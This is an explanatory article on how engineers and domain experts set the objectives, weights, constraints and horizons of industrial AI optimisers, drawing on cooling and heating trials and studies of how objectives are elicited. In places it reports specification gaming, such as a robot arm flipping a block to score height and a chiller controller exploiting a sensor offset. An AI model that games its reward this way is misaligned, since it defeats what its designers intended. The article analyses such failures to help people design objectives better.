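# Setting the objectives of industrial AI optimisers with domain experts

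## What is an objective in industrial AI optimisation?

An industrial AI optimiser is a computer system that decides how to run a plant, a cooling system or a production schedule. It searches for the decisions that score best on an objective written in advance. An objective consists of the quantities that enter the score, their relative weights, the constraints that no decision may break, and the time horizon over which the score adds up. Engineers usually write the objective with domain experts, who are people with working knowledge of the process, such as plant engineers, production planners or facility managers.

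The conventional way to control such a process is with fixed rules, such as starting the boiler when the hot-water tank falls below 60 °C and stopping it at 75 °C. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe such rules as generally robust, but limited once the system grows complex and its goals conflict. An objective specifies only how to score the result, not which action to take, so the search can find combinations of machines and hours that no rule-writer thought of. This also means that nobody can tell how the plant will behave just by reading the objective.

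### How an optimiser receives its objective

In mathematical programming, an engineer lists the decisions to make (which machine runs in which hour, say), writes a formula for their cost, and adds the limits they must respect. MIT lecture slides by de Weck and Willcox give the standard form, in which x stands for all the decisions together:

minimise J(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0, h(x) = 0, and a lower and upper bound on each decision.

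Here J is the cost. The inequalities g set limits, such as a maximum tank temperature, and the equalities h express balances, such as the heat from the boilers equalling the heat the factory uses plus the heat that goes into the tank. A solver returns a complete plan, such as tomorrow's schedule. Evolutionary search, which varies and selects candidate plans over many rounds, uses the same kind of score.

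Model predictive control solves a problem of this form repeatedly while the plant runs. Every few minutes, the controller takes fresh measurements and uses a model of the plant to predict the results of each possible sequence of actions, perhaps over the next 24 hours. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, carries out only the first action, and starts again. The engineer supplies the cost formula, the constraints and the horizon, which is how far ahead the controller predicts. With a two-hour horizon, filling the tank at noon for an evening peak only adds to the predicted cost, because the benefit comes too late to be counted.

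Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation to a training phase. A learning program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Over many runs, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to collect more reward. The engineer writes the reward function, the formula that produces the number. (A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The standard method takes one number per step, however many things matter in the plant.

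The learning program maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run and not the reward of any single step. Often later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count. Small differences near 1 have large effects in practice. Lademann and colleagues describe a controller that acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day. With γ at 0.99, a euro saved a day from now counts for less than one cent today. With γ at 0.999, it counts for about 62 cents. Storing heat for tomorrow is therefore not worthwhile at 0.99 but may well be at 0.999. A facility manager may have firm views on storage without ever having heard of γ.

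The three methods also handle limits differently. A hard constraint is a limit the optimiser may not cross, so a solver discards every plan that breaks it, however well the plan scores otherwise. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the score when something undesirable happens, so the optimiser can still choose a plan that incurs it if the gain elsewhere is bigger. Mathematical programming and predictive control allow both. The basic form of reinforcement learning has only the reward, so engineers must either turn a limit into a penalty or enforce it from outside. They can block certain actions, or return control to the old rules when a temperature leaves its permitted range, as in the heating network that Lademann and colleagues study.

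### A weight is a price

In this invented example, a small heating plant has two possible plans for the day. Plan A costs 100 euros in energy, keeps the temperature on target throughout, and starts machines twice. Plan B costs 80 euros, but the temperature falls short by 3 degree-hours (one degree-hour is one degree below target for one hour), and the machines start six times, which wears them more.

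To compare the plans with a single number, the engineer needs a weight for starts and a weight for the shortfall. Suppose a start counts as 1 euro.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | 100 euros | 80 euros |
| Temperature shortfall | 0 degree-hours | 3 degree-hours |
| Machine starts | 2 | 6 |
| Total at 5 euros a degree-hour | 102 | 101 |
| Total at 6 euros a degree-hour | 102 | 104 |

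If each degree-hour is weighted at 5 euros, Plan B's total is one euro lower than Plan A's, but at 6 euros it is two euros higher. The totals are equal when 80 + 6 + 3w = 102, where w is the weight on a degree-hour, so the preferred plan changes at about 5.33 euros.

So a weight is a price that somebody has set. Whoever typed in the 5 valued one degree too cold for one hour at 5 euros, whether or not anyone at the plant ever discussed it in those terms. An accountant can check the 80 euros against the gas bill, but has no invoice for the 5. The conversion is still unavoidable. TU Delft's course page *Multi-objective optimization using scipy* notes that a weighted objective generally needs its terms in comparable units, and euros, degree-hours and machine starts have no common unit until somebody sets conversion rates.

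The engineer also can't set the two prices one at a time. If a start counts as s euros, Plan B wins only while 3w + 4s is below 20. Raising the price of a start from 1 euro to 2 therefore lowers the turning point for the shortfall from 5.33 to 4. Above 5 euros a start, Plan A wins even if the shortfall is priced at zero. An expert who gives a sensible answer about comfort and another about wear a week later may have produced a combination she would immediately reject.

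Between 5.3 and 5.4 euros a degree-hour, the best plan in the example also jumps from six starts to two and no longer includes a cold spell, although nothing physical about the plant changes. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a paper on choosing among learned policies, warns that small adjustments to weights can change behaviour drastically, and that designers still tend to fix the weights in advance and then adjust them by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls this a "semi-blind manual process", since the engineer has to guess how each change to the formula will alter what the system does.

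Unlike a price, a hard constraint excludes any plan that violates it, however much the plan saves. If the manager rules out any shortfall, Plan B would be excluded even if it saved 1,000 euros. Hard constraints are right for limits that protect people or equipment, but using one for a preference can be expensive.

Plan B is cheaper, but Plan A is warmer and gentler on the machines, so neither is better on every goal. Both belong to what engineers call the Pareto set, the options that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another. A plan that cost 105 euros with 1 degree-hour of shortfall and four starts would not belong to it, because Plan A is better on all three measures. A computer can find the Pareto set without knowing anyone's priorities, but it cannot choose among the options in it without them. Miettinen explains in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization* that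 Pareto options have no complete order, so picking one requires extra information about preferences from a decision maker. Weights are one way to supply this information.

A weighted sum can also miss a compromise that a manager might like. Suppose the constructed example had a Plan C, at 94 euros, 2 degree-hours and five starts. It would belong to the Pareto set, since it costs less than A and has a smaller shortfall and fewer starts than B. But the average of A and B is 90 euros, 1.5 degree-hours and four starts, which is lower than C on every count. Whatever positive weights the engineer picks, C scores worse than that average, and so worse than at least one of A and B, which means it is never selected. Lecture notes for the University of Milan's *Decision Methods and Models* give the general result, that a weighted sum misses part of the Pareto set whenever options like C exist. Adding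 a constraint can help. If the shortfall is capped at 2 degree-hours, Plan B is excluded, and C beats A at, for instance, 1 euro a degree-hour and 1 euro a start. The form of the objective therefore limits which compromises the optimiser can reach, whatever weights the engineer picks.

### Proxies, and an old worry about them

Even with the price settled, the degree-hour is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcomes people at the plant care about. They want paint to dry properly and to be able to work without coats. Proxies are hard to avoid because an optimiser can only score what a sensor or a record supplies. Most proxies work tolerably well under the conditions in which people chose them.

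The concern that rewarding a measure may not produce the hoped-for result comes from the study of organisations and of money, and it predates these systems. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, about institutions that reward one thing and expect another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that this often makes sense, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once. Their defence is reasonable for people, who know what their employer hopes for as well as what it rewards, and can act on both. It does not apply to an optimiser, which receives only the reward, so a goal missing from the objective has no influence on the search.

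The other origin is monetary policy. In the early 1970s, as the British economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began to target the quantity of money as a manageable step towards their real aim, controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant it as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

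Goodhart's explanation applies only partly to a boiler house, because some of it concerns people who change their behaviour to meet a target and authorities who would like to report success. However, a relation observed under one way of running the boiler house may still fail under another. Suppose the temperature at the top of the tank tracked the warmth of the workshop for years under the old rules. A search that scores plans by the top sensor could choose one that keeps only that layer hot while the rest of the tank is lukewarm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways such failures happen.

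### Three gaps

When somebody objects to an optimiser's result, the fault can lie in any of three gaps. Each gap needs separate evidence, and a study that measures one may not address the other two.

An expert's stated objective can differ from what she wants. The manager in the constructed heating plant example might say that the temperature must never fall below target, yet when she runs the plant by hand on a quiet Sunday, she lets it fall two degrees rather than start a second boiler. She might also leave out something too familiar to mention, such as the hour's rest the older boiler needs between starts. In either case, an engineer who encodes her words exactly will get the objective wrong. Comparing her statements with her choices can reveal such gaps, but it doesn't settle which is right, since the Sunday habit may be the mistake.

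The formula can also differ from what the expert says. The manager says that it is short, deep cold spells that spoil a batch of paint. The engineer sets a penalty of 5 euros per degree-hour, so three degrees for one hour costs the same as a quarter of a degree for twelve. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a clearer example in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind about systems that satisfy the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome. In one experiment, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without any stacking. The designers knew what they wanted, and Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. A fuller specification would also have required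 the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily miss such conditions because a person doing the same task wouldn't need to be told them.

The remaining gap is between what the expert wants and what other stakeholders want. Stakeholders are all the people whose interests the decisions affect, whether or not they have a say in the design. A formula may match the manager's wishes exactly and still leave the night shift at the far end of the pipe cold and the neighbours kept awake by engines starting. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the example of an engineer who writes a single reward for managing a water reservoir, and so makes assumptions about the preferences of the actual decision maker, in this case a government. The farmers and towns downstream are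 even further removed from the engineer. Checking the formula against the expert's judgement cannot reveal this gap, because the check leaves out what the other stakeholders want.

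## How do engineers and specialists write the objective?

Writing an objective starts with interviews. Engineers ask the people who run the process what they are trying to achieve and what must never happen, and turn the answers into a list of goals. They decide which goals become hard constraints and which become scored terms, find a measurable quantity for each, and set the weights and the horizon. Then they run the optimiser, compare it with the reference controller (the existing, trusted way of running the process), and revise whatever looks wrong. In practice the steps overlap, and a team may repeat them several times.

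### Asking the specialists

Teams tend to publish their formulas but not their interviews with experts. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail than most. It describes two trials by Google, DeepMind and Trane, which supplies building control systems. A reinforcement learning controller ran the chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

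The reward was easy to write, since it was just the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. Everything else the facility managers cared about had to go into constraints. The team ended up with 83, of which 59 were on the settings themselves and 24 were on the sensor readings that would follow.

The managers had never needed to write such a list. According to Luo and colleagues, a manager can easily tell whether a situation breaks a rule, but finds it very difficult to write down all the rules in advance, especially in mathematical form. Some limits depended on values the manager had picked personally. One limit compared a water temperature with a nested formula of other readings and thresholds, some of which could change over time. The final list came from many discussions with the managers and Trane's engineers, and from Google's earlier experience with its own data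 centres.

The team also used the specialists' knowledge to test the controller's predictions, without adding it to the objective. For instance, the specialists knew that running too many chillers when little cooling is needed wastes energy. The team turned a few dozen such relationships into checks, and found that early versions' predictions of energy use did not depend on the settings at all.

### Which goals become limits

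Google's data centres, where this line of work began, had a simpler division between score and limits. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended cooling settings to human operators. The system's score was power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A data centre that draws 12 megawatt-hours while its computers use 10 has a PUE of 1.2. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy went to the computers. However, wasting more electricity inside the computers also lowers the PUE.

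One set of neural networks predicted the average future PUE. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommendation would break the operating limits. Evans and Gao report reductions of 40% in cooling energy and 15% in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. In the example above, that 15% reduction would lower the PUE from 1.2 to 1.17.

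The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators drew up a list of safety constraints, and the software checked every action against it. The local control system then checked each action against its own limits. Operators could return to the old rules at any time.

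The team also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability. Limits therefore involve a trade-off too, although the formula does not include it. Average savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, which is weaker evidence than a trial that alternates two controllers in the same weather.

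Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning, but won't count Google's data-centre cooling unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm is similar to the data-centre one, which suggests that the data-centre system also used reinforcement learning but doesn't prove it. The label makes little difference to the objective, because in both cases people had to choose a quantity to minimise, a set of limits and how far ahead to look.

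In the Trane trials, the 59 limits on settings were hard constraints, because the controller could be stopped from ever sending a forbidden setting. The 24 limits on sensor readings were more difficult to write. The managers could tolerate small violations, which suggests penalising violations rather than forbidding them, but the team found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". The team also couldn't guarantee that readings would stay within the limits, because they depend partly on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

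The team's solution did not require managers to decide how much energy saving would justify crossing a limit, a question they cannot answer. At each step the controller generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each. It discarded any combination whose predicted reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, crossed a limit. From the rest it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried another promising one to learn from the result. If none remained, the old controller took over. The drawback of this method is that it rejects a combination that would cross a limit by only a fraction of a degree, however much energy it would save.

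### Choosing what to measure

Each of those 24 limits applied to a particular sensor. In one case the managers capped the cold-water supply at 45 °F (about 7 °C), measured in the pipe that all the chillers feed. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of exactly 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy.

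Luo and colleagues list this among the controller's improvements, which is correct if the pipe sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the building was getting water two degrees warmer than the managers had allowed. The written objective could not be used to tell these cases apart, so somebody had to know which sensor to trust.

The reward also counted only energy use. One of the better strategies the controller found was to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could run less. This reduced total energy use, but the reward did not account for the water that cooling towers evaporate.

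### Setting the weights

The Trane team needed no weights because it scored a single quantity. Lademann and colleagues describe a heating network that had to be scored on several at once. The network, at the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory, has two units that burn gas to make both heat and electricity, a boiler, and heat storage tanks. The researchers list five goals for it: low operating cost, heat at the required temperature, energy efficiency, little wear on the machines, and low CO₂ emissions.

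The reward function differs from that list. It combines the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for deviating from the target temperature, for machine starts, for runs that are too short, and for a training run that ends early because the plant has left its permitted range. The penalties for starts and short runs account for wear. Lademann and colleagues name no separate term for efficiency or CO₂, so these affect the reward only through the cost of wasted gas.

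The costs were already in money, so the team set weights only for the other terms. It used the existing rule-based controller as a reference to make these weights realistic and easy to justify. This approach is appealing because operators are used to the old controller's compromises and are unlikely to be shocked by weights that match them.

In the invented heating plant, if the trusted rules always produce the warmer Plan A and never the cheaper Plan B, the implied prices of a degree-hour (w) and a start (s) must satisfy 3w + 4s ≥ 20. This rules out both prices being very low, but still allows many combinations. The inference also assumes that whoever wrote the rules considered Plan B and rejected it. If they never thought of it, the inferred prices reflect only a habit, which the new optimiser would reproduce.

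The Darmstadt team also turned part of the wear goal into a hard constraint. The manufacturer asks for an average running time of at least three hours, but the team blocked the controller from stopping any unit before it had run for three hours. This is stricter, because an average of three hours permits some shorter runs. Engineers who move a preference from the score into the constraints often tighten it like this, sometimes without anyone deciding to.

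Weights are easier to discuss when they connect quantities that managers already use. Rawat describes the system Alibaba uses to order stock for its online marketplace Tmall. Its objective combines the share of days on which a product is sold out with the number of days an item sits in the warehouse. Alibaba weights them so that reducing sold-out days by one percentage point is worth about as much as reducing storage time by two days. A warehouse manager can challenge that trade-off much more easily than a bare coefficient of 0.5.

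### Setting the horizon

Luo and colleagues chose a finite horizon over discounting partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. They also had technical reasons, including earlier research which found that finite-horizon methods perform no worse even when rewards come late. Their controller added up the predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, weighting every minute equally and ignoring everything afterwards. A manager can question whether 15 minutes is the right period, while few could question a discount factor of 0.997.

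The short horizon limited which decisions the optimiser could make. To prevent wear, the managers did not want chillers to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run required looking two hours ahead. The team wrote rules for that choice, using the specialists' knowledge and past data, instead of leaving it to the learned part of the controller. They left out the order in which chillers take turns, which matters over weeks.

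In Darmstadt the horizon had to be longer, because stored heat pays off only when electricity prices change. The researchers trained the controller on seven-day runs to cover the daily price cycle and differences between weekdays and weekends. They chose the discount factor, an important part of the objective, through an automated search rather than a conversation with an operator. The search also covered other training settings, and the researchers compared the candidates by their undiscounted return because returns calculated with different discount factors cannot be compared fairly.

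### Comparing with the reference controller

The Trane trials alternated the new controller and the old one daily for about three months at each site. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials began, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. The new controller stayed within the managers' limits about as often as the old one, which is reassuring about comfort only to the extent that the limits captured it.

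In Darmstadt the comparison went differently. Lademann and colleagues give results for 90 simulated days and for three days on the real plant.

| | Simulation, old rules | Simulation, learned | Plant, old rules | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
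| Mean running time (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Sum of rewards | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller did better on every measure except wear. Mean running time fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, still above the manufacturer's minimum. Under the weights the team had chosen, the other gains outweighed the added wear, though an operator used to 15-hour runs might disagree.

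On the real plant the controller was stable, but it did worse than the old rules on four of the five measures, and its summed penalty was about three times as large. The most striking difference was in the temperature shortfall, which rose from 1.1 °C to 3.5 °C. The controller did better only on CO₂, for which the reward had no separate term. Three days with different starting conditions are too few to read much into the 0.3-cent difference in cost, but the temperature difference is harder to dismiss.

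The controller also behaved oddly. It used the storage tank constantly, switching often between filling and emptying it, and never started the second heat-and-power unit. This steadied the temperatures but did not exploit cheap hours. Lademann and colleagues suspect three causes: the controller had no forecasts, the weights and delayed rewards gave too little support to long-term savings, and the discount factor undervalued the future. The last two are faults in the objective. The controller behaved this way in simulation too, so a better simulator alone would not have fixed this, though simulator errors probably explain much of the drop in performance on the real plant.

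### Revising the objective

Luo and colleagues found mistakes in their constraints in several ways. Sometimes the controller produced no action because the limits contradicted each other and left no options. Sometimes the old controller took a sensible action that the constraints forbade for the new one. Some limits were so tight that both controllers kept breaking them. Each time, the team worked with Trane to find the constraint responsible and fix or relax it, which took a lot of time.

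These signs all indicate constraints that are too strict. If nobody wrote a constraint down, the optimiser can violate it without producing an error message or an empty list of options, so a person who knows the plant must notice that something is wrong. In the trials, both the research team and Trane could switch the controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

Revising weights is easier if engineers have kept the underlying measurements. Rawat describes how Facebook's Horizon platform, which is used for decisions such as when to send notifications, stores each business measure separately and combines them into a reward only when training begins. Anyone who changes a weight can then retrain on the old records, which would not be possible if the log held only the combined score.

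There are many possible formulas even when everyone agrees on the goal. *Optimizing Production Planning and Control* (Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues, 2025), a Winter Simulation Conference paper, breaks the design of a reward function for production planning into eight choices. These include which indicators to use, whether the reward arrives after every decision or only at the end, whether it changes smoothly or in steps, and how to treat forbidden actions. The eight choices have 21 options in total, which gives 1,728 combinations before anyone picks a coefficient.

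The researchers tried 117 reward functions on past orders from a maker of special machinery. Finished machines wait for floor space before installation and testing, and the planners want short waits and punctual deliveries. The first reward gave a full point for no wait, half a point for a short one and nothing for a long one. It led to an average wait of 16.3 days, with 42.7% of orders on time. The best reward improved these figures to 12.8 days and 49.5%, while poor ones led to waits as long as 42.3 days or as few as 13.5% of orders on time. Counterintuitively, heavy penalties for forbidden actions made the schedules much worse, and the reward that did best on punctuality was based only on waiting time.

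This is organised trial and error, and it has limits. Wegmann and colleagues studied one task at one company, changed one choice at a time and so could miss good combinations, and took their eight choices from published research rather than from planners. They also judged the rewards by averages, which can hide a change in what the objective means. The best of their first four formulas scored each order as (1 − waiting time)², with waiting time scaled from 0 to 1. Two orders that each wait 0.5 score 0.25 each, for a total of 0.5. If one waits 0 and the other 1, the total is 1. Without the square, both schedules would total 1. Squaring therefore favours serving one customer at once and making another wait as long as possible over making both wait equally, and a sales manager may want a say in that choice.

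### Tools that draft the objective

Specialists find formulas the hardest part to write and check, so several groups have built tools to write them. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) presents a small goal language that Microsoft built into Bonsai, its platform for training industrial controllers. The user picks from five types of goal: reach a range, drive a value into a range and keep it there, avoid a range, minimise, or maximise. A specialist might ask to minimise the energy cost, with 90 euros as an acceptable level, and to avoid tank temperatures below 60 °C. The software translates these goals into formal logic and then into a reward for every step.

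The specialist no longer sets any weights, but translating the goals into a reward still introduces them. For a goal such as keeping cost below a bound, the software measures how far the value is from the bound and divides by the range of values it has sampled. When several goals must hold together, the reward depends on the one with the lowest score. Suppose cost is 10 euros over its bound and the temperature shortfall is 1 degree-hour over its own. If sampled costs span 100 euros and sampled shortfalls span 20 degree-hours, the scores are −0.10 and −0.05, so the controller works on cost. If the sampled shortfalls span only 5 degree-hours, the second score becomes −0.20 and the controller works on temperature. Which goal takes priority therefore depends on whether the samples were mild or harsh, even though the specialist wrote the same two goals.

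Zhao and Campos tried the language on balancing a ball, filling a tank, factory logistics, a chemical reactor and a drone, and the trained controllers met the stated goals. They don't report testing whether specialists write better objectives in the language than with an engineer's help. The language does clearly improve the feedback, which shows how often each goal was met and by how much it was missed. A plant engineer can use that more readily than a total reward of −297.

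More recent tools use large language models, which can start from an ordinary description of the plant. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *little m*, describe one such assistant for process industries. It summarises the user's text and process diagrams, proposes a strategy, then writes the variables, objective and constraints. The user confirms the result of each stage before the next begins. A library of 55 entries, partly drawn from the group's industrial projects, supplies typical goals and constraints.

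The researchers compared little m with two general-purpose language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model, on textbook problems. Eight raters judged 20 cases, with two to four raters per case, without knowing which system had written which answer. They preferred little m's objective function in 58% of votes, against 26% for DeepSeek and 16% for Qwen3, where random choice would give each about 33%. The preference is clear, but the raters were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, five from computer science or data science and three from control engineering. They were also choosing the best of three drafts, which could still be wrong, and nobody ran the formulas in a solver or on a plant.

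The raters also disagreed more about objectives than about decision variables, where they were often unanimous. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of turning general goals into mathematics. These were textbook problems with stated goals, so a real plant is likely to produce more disagreement. An automated comparison with the textbook objectives, which measures how many symbols two formulas share, ranked little m last at 0.518, behind DeepSeek at 0.553 and Qwen3 at 0.526. The raters' judgement probably deserves more weight, since this measure can give a correct formula a low score for using different notation, but the two results together make the 58% look less decisive.

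In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues imitated the interview. They removed facts about the process, its operating limits and its controls from the descriptions, and let little m ask a simulated user for what was missing. The user revealed a fact only in answer to a relevant question. By the automated measure, the score for constraints fell from 0.418 to 0.314 without the facts and recovered fully, to 0.423, after the questions. The score for objectives fell from 0.518 to 0.431 and regained only about a seventh of the loss, reaching 0.443. The simulated user knew every answer and gave it correctly when asked, which a plant engineer may not always do.

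## Can experts say what they want?

Little m's raters disagreed about objectives even when a textbook stated the goals, and a plant expert has to supply the goals as well. Research in decision analysis, the study of how to structure difficult choices, has found that people forget goals they care about and struggle to say how much of one goal they would give up for another. Researchers working with the chemical company Dow therefore tried to infer the weight of each goal from plans its experts had already made.

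### Goals that people leave out

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues in *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for oil and gas engineers, that people usually consider what they want too late, when they are already comparing the pros and cons of a few solutions to a problem. He recommends first writing down everything that matters, then using that list to invent options as well as to judge them.

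Keeney sorts the list into fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, and means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures improves the construction, which prevents accidents, which saves lives. An engineer who scored all four would count the same benefit several times, so Keeney would score only the lives saved. The Darmstadt reward may double count slightly, since it includes both maintenance costs and a penalty for machine starts, which cause wear.

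People can also list only means and leave out the ends. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of air pollution standards. The people who draft them usually think in parts per million of each pollutant, but stakeholders would also raise health, visibility and jobs.

In three studies, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (*Generating Objectives*, 2008) tested how complete people's lists of objectives are. They asked business students to list every objective relevant to a decision the students knew well. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked all those that mattered to them, and matched the ticked items to their own lists. A ticked item with no match was an objective they had left out.

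The first two studies were about the students' recent choice of a business school. The third was about choosing a summer internship, while the students were looking for one. The researchers gave these students a week to think about it, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder halfway through.

| Average per student | School, 62 students | School, 70 executive students | Internship, 28 students |
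|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Left out | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students left out slightly more than half of their objectives each time, and the extra week made no visible difference. They also left out important ones. In the second study, the researchers waited a week before asking each student to rank their top ten objectives, so that the students would be less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The omitted objectives had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for the others, and 35% of the students had left out the objective they ranked first. In the internship study, omitted objectives scored 6.8 out of 9 for importance and listed ones 7.4.

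A checklist might create wants as well as reveal them, because ticking a box takes no effort. Bond and colleagues reply that their participants were anonymous, and that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked only to look thorough. In the internship study they also included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. Some may still have started to care about an objective only when they read it.

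Keeney found a similar pattern in the 1990s, when he spent about an hour interviewing each of 12 executives at Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had named only 14, or 36%. The managers agreed as a group that the full list was what the company wanted. Each manager may not have personally cared about all 39, though, so they probably forgot less than the 36% suggests.

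None of these people ran a plant, and Bond and colleagues did not test whether incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. Incomplete lists may do little harm when a person makes the final choice. A student who forgot to list "near my family" will probably remember it when an offer arrives from a distant city, but an optimiser uses only the objectives it is given. Like the students, the facility managers in the Trane trials had difficulty listing all their rules.

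Some prompts help people identify their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of relevant categories. Warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better also helped. Keeney's article adds that each person should make a list before the group meets, because people in a discussion tend to stick to the ideas already raised. For an industrial team, this is a good reason to interview the maintenance engineer and the night-shift operator separately from the manager.

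### Importance depends on the range

With a complete list of objectives, experts still have to say how much of one they would give up for more of another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another, and describes 12 common mistakes in stating one. Simply asking experts how important each objective is does not avoid this difficulty.

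Suppose the manager of the invented heating plant says that comfort is twice as important as energy cost. The engineer scores each goal from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, and gives comfort twice the weight. The options are plan A, which costs 100 euros in energy and has no comfort shortfall, and plan B, which costs 80 euros and has a shortfall of 3 degree-hours. Eliminating the 3 degree-hours is therefore worth twice as much as saving 20 euros. That is 40 euros, or 13.33 euros per degree-hour.

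Now somebody adds Plan D, which costs 90 euros, has a shortfall of 12 degree-hours and starts the machines six times. Nobody would choose it, because Plan B is cheaper and warmer with no more starts. But with Plan D included, the shortfall ranges from 0 to 12 degree-hours. If the manager repeats that comfort is twice as important, eliminating all 12 degree-hours is worth 40 euros, or about 3.33 euros per degree-hour. The price of a start stays at 1 euro in the table.

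| | Plans A and B only | With Plan D added |
|---|---|---|
| Range of energy cost | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| Range of shortfall | 3 degree-hours | 12 degree-hours |
| Implied price of a degree-hour | 13.33 euros | 3.33 euros |
| Total for Plan A | 102 | 102 |
| Total for Plan B | 126 | 96 |
| Total for Plan D | – | 136 |

Adding a hopeless option has switched the choice from A to B, although the manager said the same thing both times.

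Swing weighting avoids this by asking about specific changes. The analyst describes a day on which every goal is at its worst, here 100 euros of energy and 12 degree-hours of cold, and asks which goal the manager would most like to move to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. If a degree-hour is worth 13.33 euros to her, moving the shortfall from 12 to 0 is worth 160 euros, so saving 20 euros should get 12.5 points. If the shortfall had a range of only 3 degree-hours, the same saving should get 50 points, even though her values haven't changed.

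When the range of an attribute changes, people adjust the weight they give it too little. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights in two experiments and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjusted less than they should have under both of the methods it tested. The same study found that weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better, which counts against defending a direct rating on the grounds that the expert had a normal range in mind.

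Engineers can make the same mistake without an expert in the room, as the sampled ranges in Microsoft's goal language showed.

Swing weighting has its own bias, because people start from the 100 points and don't adjust far enough. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reviews experiments in which swing weighting gave minor goals too much weight and major ones too little.

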